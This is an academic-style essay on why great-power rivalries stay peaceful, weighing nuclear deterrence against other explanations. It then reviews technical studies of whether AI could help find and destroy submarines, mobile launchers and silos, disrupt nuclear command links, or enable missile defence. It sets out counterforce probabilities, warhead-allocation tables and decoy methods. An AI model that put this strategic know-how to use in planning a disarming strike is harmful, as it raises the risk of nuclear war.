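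Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, call CINC the least effective of the measures they compare. Their view carries weight because one of them, Jacek Kugler, tested the theory with Organski. They note that CINC also puts China ahead of the United States from 1995, when few people would have said China dominated world politics. They prefer output adjusted for how well a government can tax and mobilise its people. By that measure, the Soviet Union was far weaker than the United States after 1980, and China drew roughly level around 2019.

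If output is the right measure of power, the Soviet case is a weak test of power transition theory, because the theory predicts peace while the dominant state is well ahead. The peaceful end of the Cold War is then also weaker evidence about the future. *Of ghosts and other spectres* (Fortmann and Haglund, 2014) uses it to question whether hegemonic wars must recur, but by this measure the Soviet Union collapsed without reaching parity with the United States.

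The case is still useful for studying preventive war, because the motive for such a war depends on what leaders expect. In the 1960s Paul Samuelson projected in his best-selling economics textbook that Soviet output would pass American output by the mid-1980s. Copeland's theory also concerns military power, in which the two countries were close to equal from about 1970.

China is a better test of what happens at parity. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* compares countries by net resources, roughly what a country has left after feeding, policing and protecting its people. Even by this measure, which is less favorable to China, it will be a far stronger competitor than any the United States faced in the twentieth century.

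### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularised the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. His team looked for every such case since 1500 and found sixteen, of which twelve ended in war. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that they followed the judgments of leading historians because scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

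The four peaceful cases were:

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Who had nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | Nobody |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | Nobody |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | Both from 1949 |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | Britain and France |

Twelve of the fourteen rivalries without nuclear weapons ended in war, and neither of the two with them did, which at first sight supports the nuclear explanation. If the four peaceful outcomes had fallen at random among the sixteen cases, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of both nuclear cases being peaceful.

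But Germany after 1990 is a poor example of a dangerous rivalry. It was an ally of Britain and France, American troops were stationed there, and its leaders chose not to build armed forces to match its economy. Chan also questions whether Britain and France were still ruling powers by then. Without the German case, the 5 per cent figure rises to 20 per cent. If the Soviet Union never caught up with the United States, that case must be dropped too, which leaves no nuclear cases.

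Allison's list of cases probably misses peaceful ones, although his team say they tried to include every case, which would rule out selection bias. The list is drawn from historians' books, and historians write more about rivalries that led to war than about those that faded away. The list omits, for example, China's economy passing Japan's around 2010 without a war.

Critics also object to how Allison describes the cases he does include. Levy says in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a debate about a book by Chan, that Allison wrongly treats the First World War as mainly a struggle between Britain and Germany, when German leaders were more worried about Russia. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania adds that Allison's definitions are unclear and that he leaves out other causes of war.

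The NYU GSAS Replication Study repeated the search and found 21 cases. It excluded three that were mainly about religion or royal succession, and twelve of the remaining eighteen ended in war. Removing such cases from Allison's list leaves fourteen, ten of which ended in war.

These differences affect how surprising the nuclear peace is. The chance of two peaceful transitions in a row is 25 per cent at Organski and Kugler's war rate of one half, 11 per cent at the NYU rate of two-thirds, and 2 per cent at the rate for Allison's fourteen non-nuclear cases.

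### Britain gives way to the United States

American output passed Britain's in the 1870s, and by 1916 it exceeded the whole British Empire's. The transition was less friendly than it looks in hindsight. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that war with America in the fairly near future had become "something more than a possibility".

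Salisbury understood the case for preventive war. He regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to a manageable size, and he thought Britain would not get another such chance. In 1901 the minister in charge of the navy said that the Americans could easily afford a larger fleet than Britain's, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. In 1904 the navy's senior admiral wrote that Britain could not escape "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was a waste of time.

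By the end of 1903, Britain had made concessions to the United States over territory in Canada and Latin America and over control of the future Panama Canal, and the United States had given nothing in return.

The worked example shows why a declining state might do this without facing a nuclear threat. Suppose its chance of winning falls from 30 per cent now to 10 per cent, instead of from 70 to 40. If war costs 2, fighting now is worth 1, the same as peace even if the rising state takes everything from the next period on. If war costs more, the declining state should accept peace. By the time British leaders worried about American power, they expected to lose a war in North America, and that was enough to deter them.

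Britain also had other reasons to give way. Germany was much closer and was building a large fleet, and Britain had no potential ally in the Americas against the United States. American growth was also less frightening because the Atlantic made an American invasion of Britain unlikely.

Power transition theorists put more weight on whether the challenger is satisfied with the existing order. They argue that the United States wanted a larger share of that order, not a different one. They add that the United States and Britain had similar institutions, and that British investors made money in America. Levy therefore thinks the peaceful transition is a problem for Allison's theory but not for power transition theory, which expects war only if the challenger is dissatisfied.

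However, scholars may call the United States satisfied because it did not fight, and in 1895 it did not look especially content. Researchers have tried to measure satisfaction by comparing states' alliances or the interest rates they pay, but no measure has won general acceptance. Chan also objects that power transition theorists did not count the United States as a contender in the central system even in 1938, so the clearest case of one leading state replacing another played no part in their explanation of the World Wars.

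The Anglo-American case proves that a leading state can be overtaken peacefully without nuclear weapons, but not that the United States would have let the Soviet Union or China overtake it in a world without them. Britain expected to lose a war with the United States, but American leaders in the 1990s had no reason to expect to lose a conventional war with China, although they could hardly have occupied it. Britain could also yield the Americas and keep most of its empire. For the United States, a similar concession today would probably mean giving up its leading position in the western Pacific, where it has promised to defend several allies.

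### Would the peace have held without the bomb?

Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argues that the world after 1945 might have turned out much the same without them. He names four other restraints:

- The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another.
- The United States and the Soviet Union had both won that war, and each dominated its own part of the world.
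- Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct attacks on major powers.
- Both governments believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a large one.

Mueller also thinks American industry would have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Even if the invasion had succeeded, the Soviet Union could not have stopped the United States from mobilising as it did after 1941 and fighting its way back. Stalin knew what American factories could produce because they had supplied his army with more than 400,000 trucks.

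The early American records fit this argument better than they fit the nuclear explanation. General Omar Bradley and others opposed an atomic attack on the Soviet Union because they expected it to lead to an "extended, bloody and horrible" struggle in Europe. Nitze's team feared the same thing in 1950.

The memory of war is a less reliable restraint than Mueller suggests. For many countries the First World War was about as destructive as the Second, yet the memory of it prevented another world war for only twenty years. Mueller replies that almost everyone in Europe except Hitler had learned to avoid another such war, and that the earlier war had barely touched Japan. If so, the peace depends on every great power having leaders who have learned that lesson.

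A leader can also remember how terrible the last war was and still expect the next one to be short. Mueller himself says that those who started each World War thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. An attacker can hope to escape most of the damage of a conventional war by winning quickly, but a quick victory would not protect it from nuclear retaliation if the victim has a secure second strike.

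Jervis argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons matter because both sides would be destroyed, not because each has more weapons than it needs. Britain came out of the Second World War poorer and weaker, but still better off than if it had given in to Hitler. After an all-out nuclear war, neither side would be better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid it.

Mueller compares a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the fifth floor and a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth, since anyone reasonably happy with life will do neither. The comparison fits the Soviet Union much better than the United States. The Second World War destroyed Soviet cities and killed tens of millions of Soviet people, but it left the American mainland almost untouched, and Mueller notes that American consumer spending rose by 12 per cent between 1939 and 1944. A repeat of that war would have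 been terrible for Americans, but it would not have destroyed their country.

The United States was the state with a motive for preventive war. Soviet nuclear weapons exposed American cities to destruction on a scale that no conventional enemy had been able to threaten. Mueller's argument can therefore explain Soviet restraint throughout the Cold War, but it explains American restraint after the 1950s much less well.

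Mueller also sees a longer trend away from war. The Netherlands and Sweden gave up great-power politics in the early eighteenth century, and France and Germany have lost interest in fighting each other since 1945. He counts almost no wars among the world's 48 richest countries between 1945 and 1988. Nuclear weapons cannot easily explain all of this, though American protection might explain some of it. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a major power could still start a large war of conquest in Europe.

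The argument also fits China poorly. China suffered enormously in the Second World War, yet it fought the United States in Korea five years later and attacked Soviet troops in 1969. It was dissatisfied with the status quo then and remains dissatisfied over Taiwan.

Mueller allows that nuclear weapons could help prevent war in extreme conditions. One of his examples is a major power that desperately fears it is about to lose an arms race, and that fear is close to the motive for preventive war. He thinks no such situation arose in the Cold War, so he regards the weapons as extra insurance against an unlikely disaster.

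### Bipolarity, distance, trade and conquest

In 1979 Waltz credited much of the peace to bipolarity, the division of power between two states far stronger than any others. Each had only one serious rival to watch, and neither depended on its allies enough for them to drag it into a war, as Austria had helped drag Germany into one in 1914. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union would have dominated the world even if nobody had split the atom. By 1983 he and Robert Art were instead arguing that military deployments and the fear of nuclear escalation made war between them so unlikely.

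No great-power war has followed the Soviet Union's collapse, although the danger of one should have grown if bipolarity had kept the peace. Bipolarity also cannot explain why the United States and China stayed at peace in the 1990s and 2000s, when the United States had no equal. Scholars disagree about whether China's rise has made the world bipolar again, and Lind (2024) cites writers on both sides. But Copeland expects a bipolar world to be more dangerous, and Thucydides's example was a war between two leading powers.

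Some historians attribute the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union to the distance between them, but Soviet and American troops faced each other across the middle of Germany for forty years. Distance certainly helped keep the peace between Britain and the United States, but it did not prevent the United States and Japan from fighting a war across the Pacific. Although the United States and China are also far apart, Taiwan lies just off the Chinese coast, and American forces are based nearby in Japan.

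Trade cannot explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, because they traded very little with each other. It is a better explanation for the peace between the United States and China. American imports from China grew from about $100 billion in 2000 to more than $500 billion in 2018, so many American companies would have lost heavily from a war. Yet Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners, and dependence on trade can be a reason to fight if a state expects to lose access. Japan relied on imported oil, and it attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the United States cut off its supply. If trade has kept the United States and China at peace, the danger of war should have risen since 2018, as Washington imposed tariffs and restricted exports of advanced technology. There has been no war, but a few years is too short a period to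 test this explanation.

Conquest may have become less worthwhile. Mueller points out that the United States could defeat Canada easily but would then have to govern a hostile population and would lose a valuable trading partner. George Kennan, who had helped design American policy towards the Soviet Union, never believed that Soviet leaders thought invading Western Europe was in their interest.

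The low value of conquest explains the restraint of a rising state better than that of a declining one. A declining state that attacks preventively wants to weaken its rival and does not need to profit from occupying it. The low value of conquest still restrains a declining state indirectly, because it has less to fear from a rival that would gain little by invading it. It restrains China only weakly over Taiwan, which China wants mainly for political reasons.

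### When several causes were enough

Until the early 1950s, the likely losses in another long European war and the large American economic lead were probably enough to prevent a war between the superpowers. From the late 1950s, fear of nuclear retaliation was a further restraint. Both sides also came to accept the division of Europe, and the Soviet Union never reached parity with the United States by the measure that power transition theorists prefer. Mueller has good reason to say that the Cold War peace had more causes than it needed. The Soviet case therefore cannot prove that nuclear weapons were necessary for that peace. The best evidence that they had an independent effect comes from the crises of 1961 and 1962, when the other restraints were under most strain and American officials worried that a few Soviet weapons might survive an American attack.

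The peace between China and the United States has had different causes. War memory and satisfaction with the status quo explain little of it, and bipolarity explains none of it before the 2010s. While China was growing fastest, trade and the American belief that the United States was not in decline were probably enough to prevent war, so nuclear deterrence may have added little. Both restraints have weakened since the late 2010s, so the peace now depends more on nuclear deterrence.

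Suppose that nuclear deterrence is one of three restraints, each of which could prevent a war on its own and has an 80 per cent chance of working in a serious crisis. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.8 per cent of crises. Removing nuclear deterrence raises the figure to 4 per cent. But if one of the other restraints has already gone, the risk starts at 4 per cent, and losing nuclear deterrence raises it to 20 per cent. Real restraints are not independent, since a government that feels safe because it has nuclear weapons may also find it easier to accept the status quo or trade with a rival. In that case, losing nuclear deterrence would weaken the other restraints too.

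## Technical studies of whether AI could find and disable nuclear forces

AI would weaken nuclear deterrence only if it helped an attacker destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or keep the rest from being launched. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. There would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survived, with enough missiles to destroy several cities.

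To meet the 4 per cent threshold for the chance that any submarine survives, the attacker would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of destroying each one, the same as against ten missiles in the worked example. It would have to find, identify, track and sink each submarine. If those four steps were equally reliable, each would have to work 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Listening for submarines

Radar waves and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only picks up sound, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. A submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave.

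In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) assessed the new technologies that some analysts expect to expose missile submarines. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that this would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained why the alternatives for detecting nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) fall short. Quantum sensors and new acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

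Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, consider whether radar satellites could detect submarines by the waves they make on the surface. A fast submarine at shallow depth raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

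Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calculates that a satellite using a laser to detect submarines would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. The satellite passes over about 7 kilometres of ocean every second, and the calculation assumes that three pulses must hit a submarine 10 metres wide. At one joule per pulse, this would require a 2-kilowatt laser. Clouds would still block the laser, and any other object of that size would produce a false contact.

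AI is more useful in sonar, where software has to distinguish faint submarine sounds from the sounds of the sea many thousands of times an hour. The software misses submarines if its settings are too strict and produces more false alarms than anyone can check if they are too loose. A neural network trained on enough recordings can sort these sounds better than older methods, but Stefanick reports that published systems still do worse as the submarine's sound gets fainter relative to the background. Software that joins separate detections into a submarine's path can also fail completely when false alarms are too numerous, even with unlimited computing power.

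Sanchez and Stefanick both relied on public research. Navies keep their best results secret, and AI has improved quickly, so future systems may do better than either expects. But even a much better algorithm can only use the sound that reaches the microphones, so a navy that wanted far longer detection ranges would also need more microphones or would have to place them closer to its targets. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) discusses how warming oceans change the way sound travels underwater, which may also shift detection ranges.

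### How long a search takes

Stefanick estimates how long the United States would need to find five Russian or five Chinese missile submarines already at sea. Either group would have about 3 million square kilometres to hide in. He assumes the Americans have ten attack submarines and several unrealistic advantages. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, they detect everything within 10 kilometres, they get no false alarms, and nobody tries to stop them.

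If the submarines stayed still, a thorough search would take 63 days. Finding moving submarines takes much longer because they can move into water the hunters have already searched. The hunters have about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five within 60 days and a 77 per cent chance within 180 days.

The same model shows how much AI would have to improve the search for submarines. The hunters would need about 300 days to reduce the chance of missing any submarine to 4 per cent. Doubling the detection range to 20 kilometres would cut this to about 150 days, and even with a tenfold increase the search would still take about a month. The hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the rest.

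An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it left port, as American crews did in the Cold War. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a whole fleet, but it requires many attack submarines. The United States had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, it would also need them to sink Chinese ships and protect its own.

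Following a submarine is also harder than it used to be. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to locate its target. It can keep this up only if it is faster than the target and can stay quiet at speed. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the large acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet navy.

New technology also helps the country that owns the missile submarines. It can install microphones, active sonar, mines and underwater drones near its own coast far more cheaply than an enemy can operate them from across an ocean. Its AI can learn from continuous recordings of the same waters. A missile submarine can also lead an enemy vessel following it past hidden sensors, so that ships and aircraft can chase the vessel away or sink it. Stefanick therefore expects new sensors to protect submarines near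 home more than they threaten them. His argument depends on the defender keeping control of the air and sea near its coast, which it might lose early in a long war.

### American, Russian and Chinese submarines

Stefanick thinks all three countries can keep some missile submarines safe for at least the next 20 years, but they start from different positions.

| Country | Patrol areas | Noise | Main exposure |
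|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific | Probably the quietest in the world | Leaving port |
| Russia | Barents Sea, Kara Sea and Sea of Okhotsk | Newest boats may be close to American ones | Bases near NATO territory |
| China | Bohai Gulf and parts of the Yellow, East China and South China Seas | Disputed, but noisier than American ones | Exits to the Pacific that the United States and Japan watch |

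American submarines are the safest because they are quieter, and an enemy would have to search an area at least ten times as large to find them as to find louder ones. The United States also keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

Experts disagree about how easily China's current Jin-class submarines can be detected. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that they were easier to detect than Russia's Akula class, which dates from the Cold War. But a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's "first truly survivable" missile submarine, which implies that the Jin class is not truly survivable. According to a summary of Sanchez's article, his reassurance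 likewise applies only to submarine forces that are survivable today.

The exposure of the Chinese boats matters because China is the rising power, and its ability to retaliate would deter an American preventive war. Two things reduce the danger. Jin-class submarines now carry a missile with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, so they can threaten most of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas. Submarines carry only part of China's arsenal, so an attacker that sank them all would still face silos and mobile launchers.

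### Claims of a transparent ocean

Some Chinese researchers and officials want to make the sea "transparent". In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) describes a planned five-layer network: listening stations on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that would combine their data. Chinese researchers have also tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone, though Horowitz notes that tracking submarines with it would take a huge number of sensors.

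The network is still mostly research and prototypes. Horowitz doubts that AI can make the ocean transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult. Erickson expects Chinese detection to improve a good deal inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Farther out, China has few sensors and patrol aircraft. It may also struggle to combine data from different sources in real time.

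A Chinese network near the coast would mainly threaten American attack submarines and would not expose American missile submarines in the open ocean. Because American attack submarines are the greatest danger to Chinese missile submarines, the network could make China's second strike more secure if it worked, as follows from Stefanick's argument.

Western warnings focus on drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* urges the US military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO quoted by the defence website 19FortyFive, expects that submarines will have difficulty staying hidden as sensors of every kind spread.

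Stefanick argues that a drone cannot follow a submarine for weeks without running out of energy, so it would have to hand the pursuit over to another. If drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones at sea at any time, plus many more in repair or in transit.

Horowitz's figures for newer drones somewhat weaken this argument. China is testing two designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres, enough to follow a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour for 11 weeks. If the claim is true, the main obstacle is now noise rather than range, because long-range drones generally need diesel engines, which a submarine can hear. A small nuclear reactor would avoid that problem, but Stefanick thinks it would make a drone nearly as expensive as an attack submarine.

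In peacetime, a drone might not need to hide, since it could follow a submarine openly on the high seas with active sonar. The country that owned the submarine would then know its deterrent was in danger and could send ships to jam or obstruct the drone before a war began.

### Mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think the task is easier now, though still a major challenge. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article on counterforce, they point to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and to faster ways of sending the results to commanders.

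Ordinary satellite cameras cannot find nuclear forces reliably on their own. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that darkness and cloud leave them a usable view of land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud but needs many satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office found that, under the most optimistic assumptions, 21 large radar satellites could watch fast-moving vehicles for 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Building and operating them for 20 years would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion.

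A Finnish company now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for an additional large satellite. The price per square kilometre has fallen much less than the price per satellite. But Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could keep a continuous watch, and companies can now launch them in large numbers.

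Nobody could examine that many images by eye, so AI is probably more important here than at sea. The US military has been training programs to search satellite images for signs of an enemy preparing to launch missiles. In an Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle was tested on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, but an attacker would still need to know how far to trust it.

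Because launchers are rare, even a very accurate program would pick out far more lorries than launchers. Suppose 100 launchers are among 100,000 similar lorries, and the program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It would pick out 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries. The attacker would have to strike about 1,100 vehicles and would still face retaliation from the launcher the program missed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry.

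A launcher can also move after a satellite has spotted it. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 20 kilometres away when an intercontinental missile arrived half an hour later. Weapons fired from closer range or redirected in flight would land closer to it.

The best time to attack is before the launchers leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites may reveal preparations to disperse, which would give an attacker a reason to strike right away. This is a particular problem for China because it keeps warheads in storage.

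### Deception and combined sensors

An attacker can combine photographs, radar images and intercepted radio signals to make up for the weaknesses of each. A decoy must then look right in a photograph, reflect radar like a real launcher and send convincing signals, so it costs more to build than one that only has to fool a single sensor.

Adding sensors provides more evidence but also more ways to combine it incorrectly. If a radar satellite finds a large vehicle at one crossroads and a receiver picks up a military signal near a different crossroads ten minutes later, the software has to determine whether the two detections came from one launcher, two launchers or a decoy. Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one, using AI to make the signals convincing.

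Edward Geist, a researcher at the American institute RAND, developed this line of argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. According to Karadeniz's 2025 review, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist proposes "fog-of-war machines" that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. He argues that commanders cannot reach total awareness because they would still have to reason under uncertainty, however good their sensors. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* adds that, on this view, AI could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

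AI experts and nuclear experts have disagreed about whether AI could find and disable nuclear forces. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes 2017 workshops that brought the two together. One group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates realistic fakes, disagreed, arguing that an enemy can fool most systems that learn from data. Participants in a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communication networks instead of trying to fool the AI.

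Geist's argument is strongest when the attacker needs to find every launcher, because a few good decoys can leave it unsure whether it has succeeded. The argument is weaker when the defender doesn't know what the attacker's sensors can detect, because the defender may then disguise the wrong features. The attacker has a similar problem. Fetter and Sankaran note that countries may not use all their tricks until wartime, so a system trained on peacetime data could fail when the attacker first relies on it.

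### Silos

An attacker does not need AI to find missile silos, and more accurate missiles have made silos easier to destroy. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. They think a plausible attack could destroy even 200 hardened silos.

An attacker would need many warheads to be nearly certain of success. The table assumes that each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target.

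| Warheads per silo | Warheads used on 200 silos | Average number of silos left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.02 | 2% |

Attacking China's 350 new silos with four warheads each would take 1,400 warheads, although many of the silos may be empty. AI could reduce that number by helping planners see which silos had survived and target those again. It might also help engineers improve accuracy. Lieber and Press add that accurate attackers can sometimes use low-yield nuclear weapons, or even conventional ones, which would kill fewer civilians. This might make a disarming strike easier to consider for a leader who had held back for moral reasons or who, like Eisenhower, asked what would be left after victory.

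The main countermeasure is to launch the missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. The United States keeps this option for its 400 silo-based missiles but requires both satellites and ground radars to confirm the attack. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that after radar confirmation, a president would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch if the warheads followed a ballistic path, but about 2 minutes if they came on hypersonic gliders, which stay below the radar's horizon for longer.

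AI could help a country interpret warning of a missile attack faster, but a mistaken interpretation could start the war that its missiles were meant to deter. An attacker might also use AI to interfere with the warning system. Even with perfect accuracy against silos, an attacker cannot rule out retaliation if it thinks the other side might launch its missiles before they are hit.

Lieber and Press think the most powerful states can still protect their forces, but that countries with small arsenals will find it harder.

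### Command links

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Missiles and submarines depend on warning sensors, command posts and communication links, together called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and remote sensing have made these systems especially vulnerable. It also warns that the way the United States fights conventional wars makes attacks on an enemy's command system more likely, even if Washington wants to avoid escalation.

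Governments protect their communication links mainly by having several, including buried cables, satellites, aircraft and low-frequency radio that can reach submerged submarines. The United States relies on a small number of satellites in high orbits for warning and for contact with its forces. Fetter and Sankaran propose large networks of small satellites to back up or replace them. With 30,000 satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and the owner could launch new ones to replace losses.

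Such a network would be hard to shoot down, but its satellites share software and control systems. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink, the largest satellite network, offline worldwide for about two and a half hours.

AI can search software for flaws much faster than people can, which helps both hackers and owners trying to repair the flaws first. Isolation also helps protect nuclear command systems. If a launch computer has no connection to the internet, an attacker has to introduce malicious code through an update, a replacement part or someone with access. This is difficult, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though the computers that controlled them had no internet connection. Isolation protects a launch computer better than it protects a radio receiver or warning satellite, which has to accept signals from outside.

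Encryption keeps messages secret, and related methods let a crew check that an order is genuine. An attacker who broke these codes might learn where forces are or send a false order to stand down. To stop a genuine order, the attacker would still have to jam the signal, disable the equipment or destroy the transmitter.

Some governments also prepare for a complete loss of contact. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

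An attacker that cuts the communication links has to keep them cut until it has destroyed the weapons. Half an hour might be enough to destroy missiles in silos. Stefanick's figures suggest that destroying untracked submarines would take months, during which the victim could repair a transmitter or find another way to send the launch order.

### When the chances are not independent

The opening calculation assumed that each submarine's survival was independent of the others'. But one noisy pump design, stolen patrol plan or broken code could expose several submarines at once, and a failure in the attacker's tracking system could save them all. The table shows how much such common causes change the result for ten submarines.

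| Assumption | Chance that all ten are lost | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 95% chance of being destroyed | 60% | 40% |
| Each has an independent 99.6% chance of being destroyed | 96% | 4% |
| One method has a 95% chance of destroying all ten and otherwise destroys none | 95% | 5% |
| Each has an independent 99.9% chance of being destroyed, but there is a 5% chance that the whole tracking system fails | 94% | 6% |

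A disarming strike is much easier if the submarines share a vulnerability. A method that destroys either all of them or none needs to work only 96 per cent of the time to meet the threshold.

A shared failure on the attacker's side has the opposite effect. If there is a 5 per cent chance that decoys fool the AI or that jamming disables its satellites, the attacker cannot get below the 4 per cent threshold, however well the system performs otherwise. If the system fails in this way, all ten submarines may survive, so the retaliation would be much larger than if only one had escaped by luck.

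Having several kinds of nuclear weapons protects a country against a weakness common to them all, because a method that finds submarines will not find mobile launchers. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of a country's submarines, the same chance against all its mobile launchers and the same against all its silos, its chance of destroying everything would be only 73 per cent, assuming the three results were independent. The command system is the most serious exception, since one failure there could affect all three.

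The attacker's knowledge also matters. A government might think there was a 10 per cent chance that its submarines had some unknown common flaw, and still consider its deterrent strong. An enemy that had found the flaw could estimate the probability of retaliation, s, at close to zero, and would have good reason to keep the discovery secret. Geist and Lohn warn that a tracking system can be destabilising if governments merely believe it works, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. An attacker could test its system for years by following submarines and launchers in peacetime, but could not test it against all the enemy's wartime decoys and jammers until the attack had begun.

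## Technical studies of missile defence

An attacker that can shoot down missiles in flight does not have to destroy them all before launch. If an attack on ten submarines leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, defences with a 90 per cent chance of stopping every missile the survivors fire would reduce the retaliation probability, s, to the 4 per cent threshold.

Stopping every warhead is much harder than stopping most of them. The table shows the chance that at least one warhead gets through, assuming that the defence has the same chance of stopping each one, independent of the others.

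| Chance of stopping each warhead | 5 warheads fired | 20 warheads fired | 400 warheads fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| 99.8% | 1% | 4% | 55% |

Even the best defence in the table would probably fail against the more than 400 warheads on China's intercontinental missiles. But the same defence would keep the risk at 4 per cent against 20 warheads that survived a first strike. Missile defence therefore threatens a country's second-strike capability mainly when combined with counterforce strikes.

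Each of the 44 American ground-based interceptors carries a kill vehicle, which destroys a warhead by colliding with it. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success. Four shots would then stop a warhead 96 per cent of the time, and eight would stop it 99.8 per cent of the time. Firing eight at each of 20 warheads would take 160 interceptors, and the United States has enough for five warheads. Even 160 might not be enough, because the interceptors rely on the same sensors and a decoy that fools one may fool them all.

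### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched together. It divides a missile's flight into three phases.

In the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume that satellites can see. The missile still holds all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy them all. But the interceptor has to be close by, and many Russian and Chinese silos are far inland.

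In the midcourse phase, the engines have stopped and the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That is long enough for a few bases to defend the whole United States, and all 44 American interceptors work in this phase. But space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. An enemy can release many balloons as decoys or hide the warhead inside one.

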